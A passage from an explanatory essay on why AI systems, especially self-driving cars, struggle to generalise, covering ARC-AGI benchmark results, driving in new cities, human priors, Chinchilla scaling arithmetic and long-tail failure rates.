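Chollet wanted the measure in order to separate skill from the ability to gain skill. A chess program may play well because programmers built in their own knowledge, or because it practised far more than any person could. Either way, its skill does not show that it could learn anything else. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A learner gets more credit for tasks with high generalisation difficulty, and less if it started with a lot of relevant knowledge or needed a lot of practice. *On a measure of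 intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, treats this efficiency as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Generalisation difficulty makes sense under any definition of intelligence, so the account of driving's history does not depend on which view is right.

### Large tasks and hard tasks

The formula depends on the length of a program but not on how long it takes to run, so it gives a low value to some tasks that need enormous computing power. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every continuation to the end of the game would fit on a few pages, but no computer could finish running it.

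| Task | Computation | What practice leaves out | Generalisation difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chess | Impossibly large | Nothing, since the rules never change | About 0 |
| Driving one bus route | Large | Roadworks, accidents and other changes | Low |
| Driving in any city, after practice in one | Hardly larger | Local rules, signs and road layouts | Higher |
| Translating into a language absent from the training text | Small | Nearly every word | Close to 1 |

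The values in the last column are guesses, but their order is probably right. They also depend on the training as well as the task. Driving in Singapore becomes easier in Chollet's sense once the training includes Singapore, so the claim that driving is intrinsically hard to generalise is incomplete without a description of what the driver has practised on.

The hardware account explains slow progress in chess well, because the program existed and lacked only speed. To account for failures outside the training situations, it must also explain where the missing information comes from. No amount of calculation will give a program the Kalamang word for "box" if it has never seen the language. Defenders of the account could reply that larger networks learn more general rules from the same practice, that more computing power allows extra practice in simulators, or that a program with time to search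 can work out the answer from clues in the new situation.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, that tests the last of these replies. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. Solving them requires only knowledge that children usually have by the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles solved 97 and 98 per cent of them.

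Language models did very badly at first. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved 5 per cent in 2024, although simple programs that tried out possible rules had reached up to 50 per cent years before. These figures come from *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, on OpenAI's o3, a new kind of model that wrote out long chains of reasoning and made many attempts at each puzzle. With 6 attempts, o3 scored 75.7 per cent at about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5 per cent at $4,560 per puzzle, whereas a person would cost about $5 per puzzle.

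The extra compute therefore roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. If another halving also took 172 times as much compute, each puzzle would cost about $780,000. Two measurements can't establish a trend, but they show that computation during the test can produce some generalisation, though it is expensive.

Chollet attributed the result mainly to a new idea: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." But Sutton had named search as one of the two general methods that improve with computing power, and o3 seems to have searched through possible lines of reasoning. The result fits both accounts, because OpenAI had to work out how to train a model to search in this way, and the search then needed a great deal of compute.

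OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75 per cent of the public practice puzzles. The version it released in April 2025 was a different model that used less compute and had no direct training on the puzzles. That model scored 41 per cent at low effort and 53 per cent at medium effort, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop was due to the lack of direct training.

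A much smaller program gives clearer evidence for the importance of ideas. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle. It looks for the most compact description of the examples in that puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Chollet and colleagues put its score at 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. It needs at most about 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per puzzle. In 2012, AlexNet's two graphics cards could have done that many in about three hours at full speed. The score is not strictly comparable with GPT-4o's, because the puzzles were different. Still, CompressARC apparently does better than GPT-4o on this test, and researchers had enough hardware to run it twelve years before GPT-4o.

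### The scores of 2025 and 2026

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, appeared in March 2025. Each of its puzzles was solved by at least two members of the public, though no more than ten people tried it.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 as released, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Best entry in the 2025 competition | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
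| Gemini 3 Pro with extra software by the company Poetiq | 54% | $31 |

The competition used a separate hidden set, so its score is only roughly comparable with the others. Poetiq's software, which makes the model check and revise its answers repeatedly, raised the score by 23 points at 38 times the cost, another sign that computation during the test helps. But in February 2026 Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77 per cent for about a dollar per puzzle. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute, but such a large fall in price alongside a better score suggests that Google improved the model itself, whether by more training, better training or practice on similar puzzles.

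ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and loses marks for using more moves than people typically need. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

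ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for OpenAI's newest model in September. The table shows four of the model's six settings for how much it reasons. The costs are for a whole run through the test's games, not for one game.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
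| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Both columns use the same network, so training compute can't explain the difference between them. The better results also cost less. Much of the model's apparent inability to cope with new games came from forgetting its earlier reasoning, which OpenAI had already found with its previous model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change to the harness for that model. People also remember their own reasoning as they play, so the Provider Adapter harness is arguably fairer for comparing the model with people.

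The Standard harness is better for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large rise for one new model.

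### Better models or familiar puzzles?

The scores have two possible explanations. One is that larger training runs and longer reasoning have made models better at working out unfamiliar rules. The other is that developers have trained them on so many similar puzzles that the rules are now fairly familiar.

Chollet and colleagues have some evidence for the second. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers and never mentions colours, but Gemini 3's reasoning referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC's designers had assigned to them, so it had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training. They think this helped with the hidden puzzles, which resemble the public ones, but could not say how much. Practice on thousands of similar puzzles could teach a model which kinds of rule to try, even though knowing the colours does not reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

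This explanation is less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, because its games are a new format. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep finishing the games in fewer moves than AI, even if AI learned to finish them. But some of the games are public, and OpenAI could have trained on them or on games like them. ARC Prize also stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

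The best test would be to train two copies of a model, one with puzzles of this kind and one without, and compare their scores. Only the developers could do this at full scale. Until one of them does, the safest conclusion is that models have become much better at unfamiliar puzzles, and that an unknown part of the improvement came from training on similar ones.

This distinction matters less for a carmaker. If a company can train its cars on every kind of road they will meet, they don't need to handle a new kind. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI could reliably take over a task if its training covered the necessary knowledge and the developer could check the results automatically. A simulator can detect collisions automatically and supply practice on roads where the cars have never driven.

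### From Boston to Singapore

The best controlled study of driving in a new city is *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026). It trained a network to imitate drivers in Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The training set had 3,200 nine-second scenes, or eight hours of driving. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination within the nine seconds.

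| Training | Success in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% |
| Imitation of Boston drivers, then self-play on Singapore's map | 87–94% |

The first two rows show that it is easy to overstate a failure to generalise. The network trained on scenes from Boston failed in 58 per cent of runs, but one trained on the same number of scenes from Singapore failed in 45 per cent, so the change of city accounts for less than a quarter of the Boston network's failures. Most of the rest presumably occurred because the network had only eight hours of examples to imitate.

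In self-play, copies of the network drive all the cars in the simulator and learn from the results. Each copy gained a point for reaching its destination and lost three quarters of a point for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty for driving differently from the original network was meant to stop the cars from driving in ways no person would. The researchers needed Singapore's street map, its speed limits and a rough idea of traffic density, but no recordings of its drivers. Training took 72 hours on one data-centre graphics card. The share of runs in which a car left the road fell from 36 per cent to about 1 per cent.

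Wang and colleagues also gave the Boston network the same self-play training on Boston's streets. Its driving in Singapore improved somewhat, but remained far behind that of the network that had practised on Singapore's map. The two networks had the same training budget and learning method, so the difference came from the map. Compute helped the network generalise, but only after someone had supplied Singapore's map. Adding recordings of Singapore's drivers as well brought only a modest further gain.

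These results come from a simulator in which the network does not interpret camera images. Besides, a car that fails in even 6 per cent of nine-second scenes is far from fit for the road. Networks that do use cameras also get worse in a new city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on SparseDrive, a network trained only on recordings from Boston. Its planned path was on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston, and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres away in three districts of Singapore. Letting the network adapt during the test recovered between 10 and 36 per cent of the lost accuracy.

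The size of this loss depends on the study. *RoCA* (2025) reports an error of only 0.544 metres for SparseDrive after the same move, which RoCA's training method reduced to 0.492 metres. Figures from the two studies are therefore not comparable. *CityGen* (2026) uses the new city's detailed maps to generate artificial camera images in that city's style. Training on these images also improved planning in cities the network had not seen.

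Wider practice also helps. Naumann and colleagues drew their recordings from more than ten countries and tested their networks only in areas absent from the training data. Predictions kept improving as the training data grew, so what the networks learned carried over to new places. But the researchers deliberately kept the mix of conditions the same in training and testing, with about 5 per cent of the driving on snow or ice in both. We can therefore infer little from their results about how a car that has only driven on dry roads would handle its first snowfall.

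### What the companies do before they open

In a new city, Waymo first has people drive its cars to record a detailed map, then tests the software with a specialist behind the wheel. In Tokyo, for example, human drivers began collecting data in 2025. Waymo says it needs fewer local adjustments with each new city. This fits Chollet's measure, because the software has less to learn from each new city as its training covers more of them. However, Waymo doesn't publish how well its cars drove in each city before the adjustments, so outsiders can't check the claim.

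Wayve, a British company that relies less on detailed maps, reports that software trained to drive in Britain needed about 500 hours of American recordings, collected over eight weeks, to drive as well in the United States. That is about a thousandth of the driving in Waymo's scaling study. If the claim is right, most of what a car learns in one country is useful in another, even one where people drive on the other side of the road. According to Wang and colleagues, Wayve's network can drive in sufficiently similar cities without local recordings, but needs them where traffic is very different. Wayve ran these tests with a safety driver, so they show competent driving but not the reliability that a driverless taxi needs.

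Tesla had less local practice to use when it released its supervised software in China in February 2025. Chinese rules prevented the company from taking recordings out of the country, and Musk said that it had used internet videos of Chinese streets instead. Bus lanes, which are open to other cars only at certain hours, were a particular problem. Owners soon posted recordings of their cars driving in bicycle lanes and turning from the wrong lane. The cars could clearly steer and avoid traffic in China. It was mainly knowledge of the local rules that they lacked, and a faster on-board computer would not have supplied it.

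Snow and motorways change the driving conditions rather than the place. Waymo has sent cars to Michigan and upstate New York to practise in winter weather, which suggests it doesn't expect practice in Phoenix to be enough. Motorways have no pedestrians or junctions, and Navlab could steer along them in 1995. Yet Waymo did not offer motorway rides to the public until November 2025, five years after it opened in Phoenix, and it withdrew them a year later. By then its cars had practised plenty on motorways, but not enough with rare events such as lane closures.

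## Why people need so much less practice

People learn to drive with far less practice than any of these cars. California requires learners under 18 to spend 50 hours at the wheel with an adult before the test, and some people learn in about 20. Waymo's scaling study alone used 447,000 hours of recordings, about 9,000 times the California minimum. Even a lifetime of driving is much less practice than the cars have had. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 650,000 miles. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 400 times that distance by June 2026, and Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its supervised software, about 15,000 times as far.

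The comparison slightly exaggerates people's advantage, because new drivers crash much more often per mile than experienced ones, and Waymo could not have removed the supervisors from its cars at that level of skill. Even so, the difference is large enough to need explaining. People may learn quickly because they already know so much about the world, because a brain is larger than any network in a car, or because the brain learns by a better method. A larger brain would support the hardware account, and a better method would support the difficulty account. Prior knowledge could support either, depending on what it takes to give a machine the same knowledge.

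### What players bring to a new game

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people's existing knowledge speeds up learning. The researchers built a game in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, fetches a key and opens a door. Players got no instructions. The researchers then redrew the game in versions that hid familiar cues but kept the same layout and shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version.

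| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Patterns fill the empty space, hiding where the figure can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Space is filled, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
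| Objects are plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects are hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped players, but they benefited more from two general assumptions, that anything that stands out is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Without any of the visual cues, they moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The elevenfold increase in time may understate the effect, because many players gave up and nobody could play for longer than 30 minutes.

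To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran a learning program on a smaller game. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces the figure could use made no significant difference to the program. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attributed this to the program's convolutional network, which has a version of the assumption that similar things look alike built in.

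People finished a similar small game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 once the researchers had removed the visual cues. The program took about 4 million either way. Removing the cues cut people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600, which leaves most of it unexplained. But people playing without the cues still knew a lot, for instance that things fall downwards and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

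In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues did the reverse and added prior knowledge to a program. With built-in notions of objects, physics, agents and goals, it learned 90 simple games about as quickly as people do. The program received the objects as a list, so it did not have to learn to recognize them in images. Still, the result suggests that much of people's speed comes from what they already know, and that a fairly ordinary learning method can be quick if it starts with the same knowledge.

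### Does childhood count as practice?

A learner driver has spent 16 years seeing, moving and watching traffic. Samuel Knoche, who blames the car's memory in his LessWrong post, treats driving lessons as a short final stage of training after about two decades of preparation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, replies that even if we count those 16 years, people need at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla.

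Sixteen years at 15 waking hours a day make 87,600 hours, which we can compare with several measures of driving experience.

| Driving experience | Hours | Multiple of 16 waking years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training set in the NVIDIA study | 8,192 | 0.09 |
| Waymo's scaling study | 447,000 | 5 |
| Waymo's driverless miles, at 12.5 miles an hour | 22 million | 250 |
| Tesla's supervised miles, at 30 miles an hour | 330 million | 3,800 |

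Only Tesla's mileage gives a gap as large as Patel's. Mileage may also overstate the amount of training data, since most miles are uneventful and a company may train on only a small part of them. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and counting those could make the gap as large as Patel's again. Outsiders don't know how much data was used to train the networks that now drive the cars, so the gap is uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

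Fifty hours of driving lessons add less than 0.06 per cent to a teenager's hours of experience, yet they turn someone who can't drive into someone who can. An hour of childhood therefore can't be equivalent to an hour of driving. Childhood must supply general abilities, such as judging speed and guessing what a pedestrian will do next, while the lessons teach the controls and the traffic rules.

Patel doubts that the amount of sensory experience matters, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same point, and adds that more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching a sighted person's brain is visual. The pseudonymous writer Gwern is more cautious in the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, acknowledging that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but saying that their ability to reason about new problems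 is often normal.

The intelligence of blind people is good evidence that people don't need huge amounts of visual data to become intelligent. It is weaker evidence about driving, which depends on sight. It doesn't show how many hours of lessons a sighted teenager would need without 16 years of practice at seeing.

The two sides also disagree about how much data the senses provide. Knoche estimates that the optic nerves send about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits by the age of 12. At his rate of 4 bits per token of text, this equals 600 trillion tokens, 15 times the largest training set of any open language model he lists. Patel puts all sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The estimates differ partly because neighbouring points and successive moments in a visual scene are nearly the same, and nobody knows how much of the signal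 is new information. For driving, it is safer to compare hours, since both the teenager and the car mostly receive moving images.

Evolution might have provided some of the training before birth. Patel objects that the human genome is too small for this. He puts it at 3 GB, while the largest models take up terabytes. The genome is in fact nearer 0.75 GB, since each of its about 3 billion positions holds one of four letters. It therefore can't list the strength of every connection in a trained brain, but it doesn't need to, because a useful prior can be very short. The assumption built into convolutional networks, for example, takes only a few lines of code.

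Patel's best argument is that trained models still learn slowly. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, he writes, but even a model that has read most of the internet needs many expert examples. Similarly, Wayve's British-trained software needed its 500 hours of American recordings, while British tourists rent cars in the United States and manage on the first day. What people learn in childhood can't explain all of this difference, because the software had also already trained on a lot of driving.

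Knoche points out that language models can also learn quickly from text they are given. A model that reads the manual of an unfamiliar program can often use the program correctly at once, without any change to its parameters. However, it retains what it learned only while the text stays in its working memory. Drivers have to retain what they learn in a lesson, and current models are much slower at that kind of learning.

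### How much data could a larger network save?

Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance. Knoche thinks this may explain part of the brain's advantage. He estimates that the brain has perhaps 15 times as many synapses as the largest language models have parameters. Patel replies that even an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth as much data. He doesn't show the calculation, but we can derive the figure from a formula for language models.

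Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula, named after their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

- L is the loss in predicting the next token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
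- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can always predict what a writer will say next.
- A/N<sup>a</sup> is the additional loss because the network is finite.
- B/D<sup>b</sup> is the additional loss because the training is finite.
- A, B, a and b are constants, which the researchers chose to fit their results.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can afford a larger network only by using less data. Suppose the developer makes the network 1 per cent larger and cuts the data by 1 per cent. The size term then falls by about a per cent of its value, and the data term rises by about b per cent of its value. At the best division of the budget, the gain and the loss cancel:

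a × A/N<sup>a</sup> = b × B/D<sup>b</sup>

The size term A/N<sup>a</sup> therefore equals b/a times the data term, and the two together make (1 + b/a) × B/D<sup>b</sup>. In an infinitely large network, the size term disappears. If this network trains on a smaller amount of data, D′, it reaches the same loss when

B/D′<sup>b</sup> = (1 + b/a) × B/D<sup>b</sup>

Cancelling B and rearranging gives the saving in data:

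D/D′ = (1 + b/a)<sup>1/b</sup>

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that a and b usually come out nearly equal. The saving is then 2<sup>1/b</sup>, so it depends only on how quickly more data reduces the loss.

Researchers have published several sets of constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the results of Hoffmann and colleagues from a published chart and found that their software had stopped before reaching the best fit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from a different collection of text. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raised the sum of the formula's size and data terms to a power k. This change doesn't affect the best division of the budget, so the same derivation applies.

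| Constants from | a | b | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, first set of models | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, second set of models | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

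If Videau and colleagues fit the original formula to the same two sets of models, the savings are 14-fold and 8-fold, so Patel's "factor of ~10" is about right. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a network 15 times the best size would give only about a 4-fold saving.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, an infinitely large network could match it with about 190 billion tokens. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 200 million words by adulthood, so the infinite network would still need nearly a thousand times as much text. If the formula holds at such sizes, size alone can't explain why people learn language from so few words.

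### Why the limit may not apply

The limit assumes that the developer divides the budget in the best way. Many companies instead train a small model for much longer, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the size term for that model is about 5.5 times the data term, so an infinitely large network could match it with about 170 times less data.

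If Knoche is right that the on-board computer keeps a car's network too small, cars are in the same position, and larger computers could reduce the data needed by far more than Patel's limit allows. Waymo's results show no sign of this for planning, but it may be true for interpreting images.

The formula also has to hold far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. The brain has nearly 10,000 times as many synapses as Hoffmann and colleagues' largest model had parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 50 times the compute. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute increased.

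A huge network with little data might do worse than the formula predicts, in which case size would save even less data. By Patel's estimate of 200 million words, a person gets about one word for every 750,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five training runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70 per cent higher than models with similar budgets. Nobody knows why the five runs went badly, and better training settings might have lowered their losses. Videau and colleagues found that the original formula makes its largest errors when the network is very large or very small for its data, and that increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest.

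Finally, the formula describes one method of training, in which the network goes through the text once. Other methods would have different constants. For example, repeating the same text up to four times works almost as well as using the same amount of new text. Patel's conclusion still holds, because he is writing about scaling up current models, but we can't use the limit to work out how far a large network could get with better training. The constants also all come from text, and a car may need a different amount of data.

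### Do we already know the missing methods?

Byrnes avoids these difficulties by giving his imagined program the same experience as the teenager: 18 years of general learning, then 30 hours of lessons. He argues that if any known program could learn to drive this way, somebody would have done it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. Since nobody has, he infers that the brain uses methods AI researchers don't have.

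We can't safely infer that something is impossible because nobody has done it, especially when the experiment would be expensive. The experience itself wouldn't be the main expense, since eighteen years of waking life is about 100,000 hours, less than a quarter of the recordings in Waymo's scaling study. But a program can't try things and see what happens using recordings of other people, so it would also need rich virtual worlds. It might also need a network so large that no company would pay to train it for one experiment. Byrnes rejects this explanation, although he concedes that it is coherent to view the brain as a very large version of current networks. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life, plan with their own predictions, and have a structure quite unlike a Transformer's.

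Knoche expects the missing ideas, especially those for learning while acting and for finding one's way in space, to resemble known methods and to need less data by using more computation. He cites a method in which developers train a model to write new documents related to existing ones, then train on both the new and the existing documents. With a fixed collection of text, this achieved up to 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought.

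Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could both run a program with human abilities and train it from scratch. Knoche thinks training would take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best gaming card. If Byrnes is right, the hardware for learning to drive as people do already exists, but the ideas are missing. If Knoche is right, some of the ideas are known, but using them at full scale still takes too much computing power.

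The companies already make some use of general experience. Waymo's World Model, which generates artificial camera images and lidar readings for training its cars, is based on Genie 3, a Google program that generates many kinds of virtual world. Waymo therefore benefits from experience unrelated to driving. This differs from Byrnes's experiment because Waymo also uses its huge collection of real driving data.

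### Practising in an imagined world

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. A program with one can practise on predicted outcomes, much as a driver can imagine braking too late without having an accident. It therefore needs less real experience, as two recent programs show.

Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 (2025) on 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players dig for materials and build tools. First, the program learned to predict how the screen changes after each mouse movement or key press. Then it practised inside these predictions and learned which actions led to rewards. It became the first program to find diamonds without playing the real game during training, and did better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data. But finding a diamond takes many steps,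 and it succeeded in less than 1 per cent of its attempts.

The most relevant result for driving is that Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it could about the effects of actions when it was trained on all the video but given the mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 hours of it. By analogy, a car might learn how traffic moves from ordinary video and need a much smaller set of recordings to learn what the steering wheel and pedals do. A teenager learning to drive after years in the passenger seat does something similar.

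EfficientZero V2 (2024), the program that Knoche would scale up for driving, gets about two hours of experience with each of 26 old Atari games. Before it acts, it predicts the results of several possible actions and uses most of its computation on the promising ones. It also reanalyses old experience with its improved model and learns from it again. The human scores come from a tester who had also practised each game for about two hours.

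| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program won 15 of the 26 games. It tends to win games where quick reactions earn points often, and to lose those where players have to explore or plan for a long time before they score. In Private Eye, the player is a detective who searches a town for clues and stolen objects. A person understands this quickly, but a program that starts with no knowledge has to find a reward by accident before it can learn what to look for. Dubey and colleagues found something similar when they hid the meaning of objects from people. World models can therefore help programs make better use of experience, but they do not replace the knowledge people use to decide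 where to look.

Byrnes objects to leaving imagined practice out of the count. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, played tens of millions of games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still want to know about the millions of imagined games, because people also have to spend time imagining and can't take in much else while they do it. Whether to count imagined practice depends on the question. A company that is short of recordings needs fewer of them if its car can practice on imagined miles. But when the car's learning method is compared with a teenager's, those miles count as practice, and the gap is as wide as before.

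People can also choose what to practise. A learner looking for the point at which a brake pedal starts to bite, among 1,000 possible positions, can find it in 10 attempts by always testing the middle of the remaining range. Testing positions at random would take hundreds of attempts to get as close. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers whether such choices could explain the whole gap, but notes that what children choose to explore doesn't look especially informative. Learner drivers still practise what they are bad at, and an instructor tells them what went wrong. A network that imitates recordings has neither advantage, though one that learns in a simulator gets feedback on its own mistakes.

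### The same method on a larger scale?

The hours that teenagers and fleets spend driving can't show whether brains use a different method, because they give only one point on each learning curve, and at different levels of skill. Measuring how quickly errors fall with practice would be more informative. Suppose errors are proportional to practice<sup>−b</sup>. If b is the same for people and networks, people need the same fraction of a network's practice at every level of skill, and a head start or a larger brain could explain the difference. If b is 0.35 for the network and 0.7 for people, cutting errors to a tenth takes the network about 720 times as much practice, but a person only 27 times as much. In the Chinchilla formula, a larger network shrinks the size term but leaves b unchanged, so a consistently higher b for people would suggest a different method.

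The comparison would have to use networks with broad experience, since prior knowledge can also make early progress look fast. A developer could train increasingly large general networks on the same 100,000 hours of varied experience, then measure how many hours of driving each needs to reach a learner's standard. The test could run in a data centre, so the networks would not have to fit in a car's memory. If the number of hours kept falling towards 30 as the networks approached the size of a brain, Knoche would be right and the hardware account would gain strong support. If it levelled off at several hundred, larger versions of the same method would not be enough.

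Levelling off would not rule out hardware as a partial cause, however. The missing method might work well only in very large networks, in which case researchers who tried it on small computers would have seen no benefit.

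## The long tail of rare cases

The closed lanes that led Waymo to take its cars off the freeways belong to what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together common enough to matter. On a chart of situations ordered from most to least common, the curve drops steeply and then stays just above zero for a long way.

People use "long tail" for three kinds of event. Some are rare, like a flooded road that one car meets once in several years. Some are new, with nothing like them in the training data. Others are dangerous, because a mistake could kill someone. A school bus letting children off is common, but driving past one is dangerous. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume may be new to the software, yet a car that treats him like any other pedestrian will do no harm. Driving more miles helps with rare events, but new events require the software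 to generalise, and dangerous ones may call for caution more than practice.

### What each nine costs

Suppose that the k-th most common kind of situation has a frequency proportional to k<sup>−s</sup>, where s is greater than 1. With s = 2, the most common kind makes up 61 per cent of all situations, the tenth 0.6 per cent and the hundredth 0.006 per cent. Suppose also that a driver copes with every kind it has met before and fails at every other. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, works out how often such a learner fails. The reasoning is roughly this:

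1. After n situations, the driver has probably met the kinds with a frequency above 1/n and missed the rest.
2. k<sup>−s</sup> equals 1/n when k = n<sup>1/s</sup>, so the driver knows roughly the first n<sup>1/s</sup> kinds.
3. All kinds after the K-th have a combined frequency proportional to K<sup>−(s−1)</sup>.
4. With K = n<sup>1/s</sup>, the chance that the next situation is of an unseen kind is therefore proportional to n<sup>−(s−1)/s</sup>.

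For s = 2 the chance is about 0.69/√n, which is 0.7 per cent after 10,000 situations and 0.07 per cent after a million. The table compares this with other ways frequencies could fall. Its last column assumes that a fleet's total mileage doubles every five months, as Waymo's did between early 2023 and June 2026.

| Frequencies | Chance that the next situation is new | Experience for a tenfold cut | Time for a tenfold cut |
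|---|---|---|---|
| Fall as k<sup>−1.5</sup> | Falls as n<sup>−1/3</sup> | 1,000 times as much | 50 months |
| Fall as k<sup>−2</sup> | Falls as n<sup>−1/2</sup> | 100 times as much | 33 months |
| Fall exponentially | Falls as 1/n | 10 times as much | 17 months |
| m kinds, all equally common | e<sup>−n/m</sup> | 2.3m more situations | Ever shorter |

In Cruise's study, which gives a hint about real roads, about 55 times as many examples cut planned collisions by 80 per cent. If the reduction followed the formula, s would be about 1.7, and cutting collisions tenfold would take about 300 times as much data. Two measurements can't confirm the formula, though.

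Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, described progress differently when he spoke to Patel in October 2025, calling it a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

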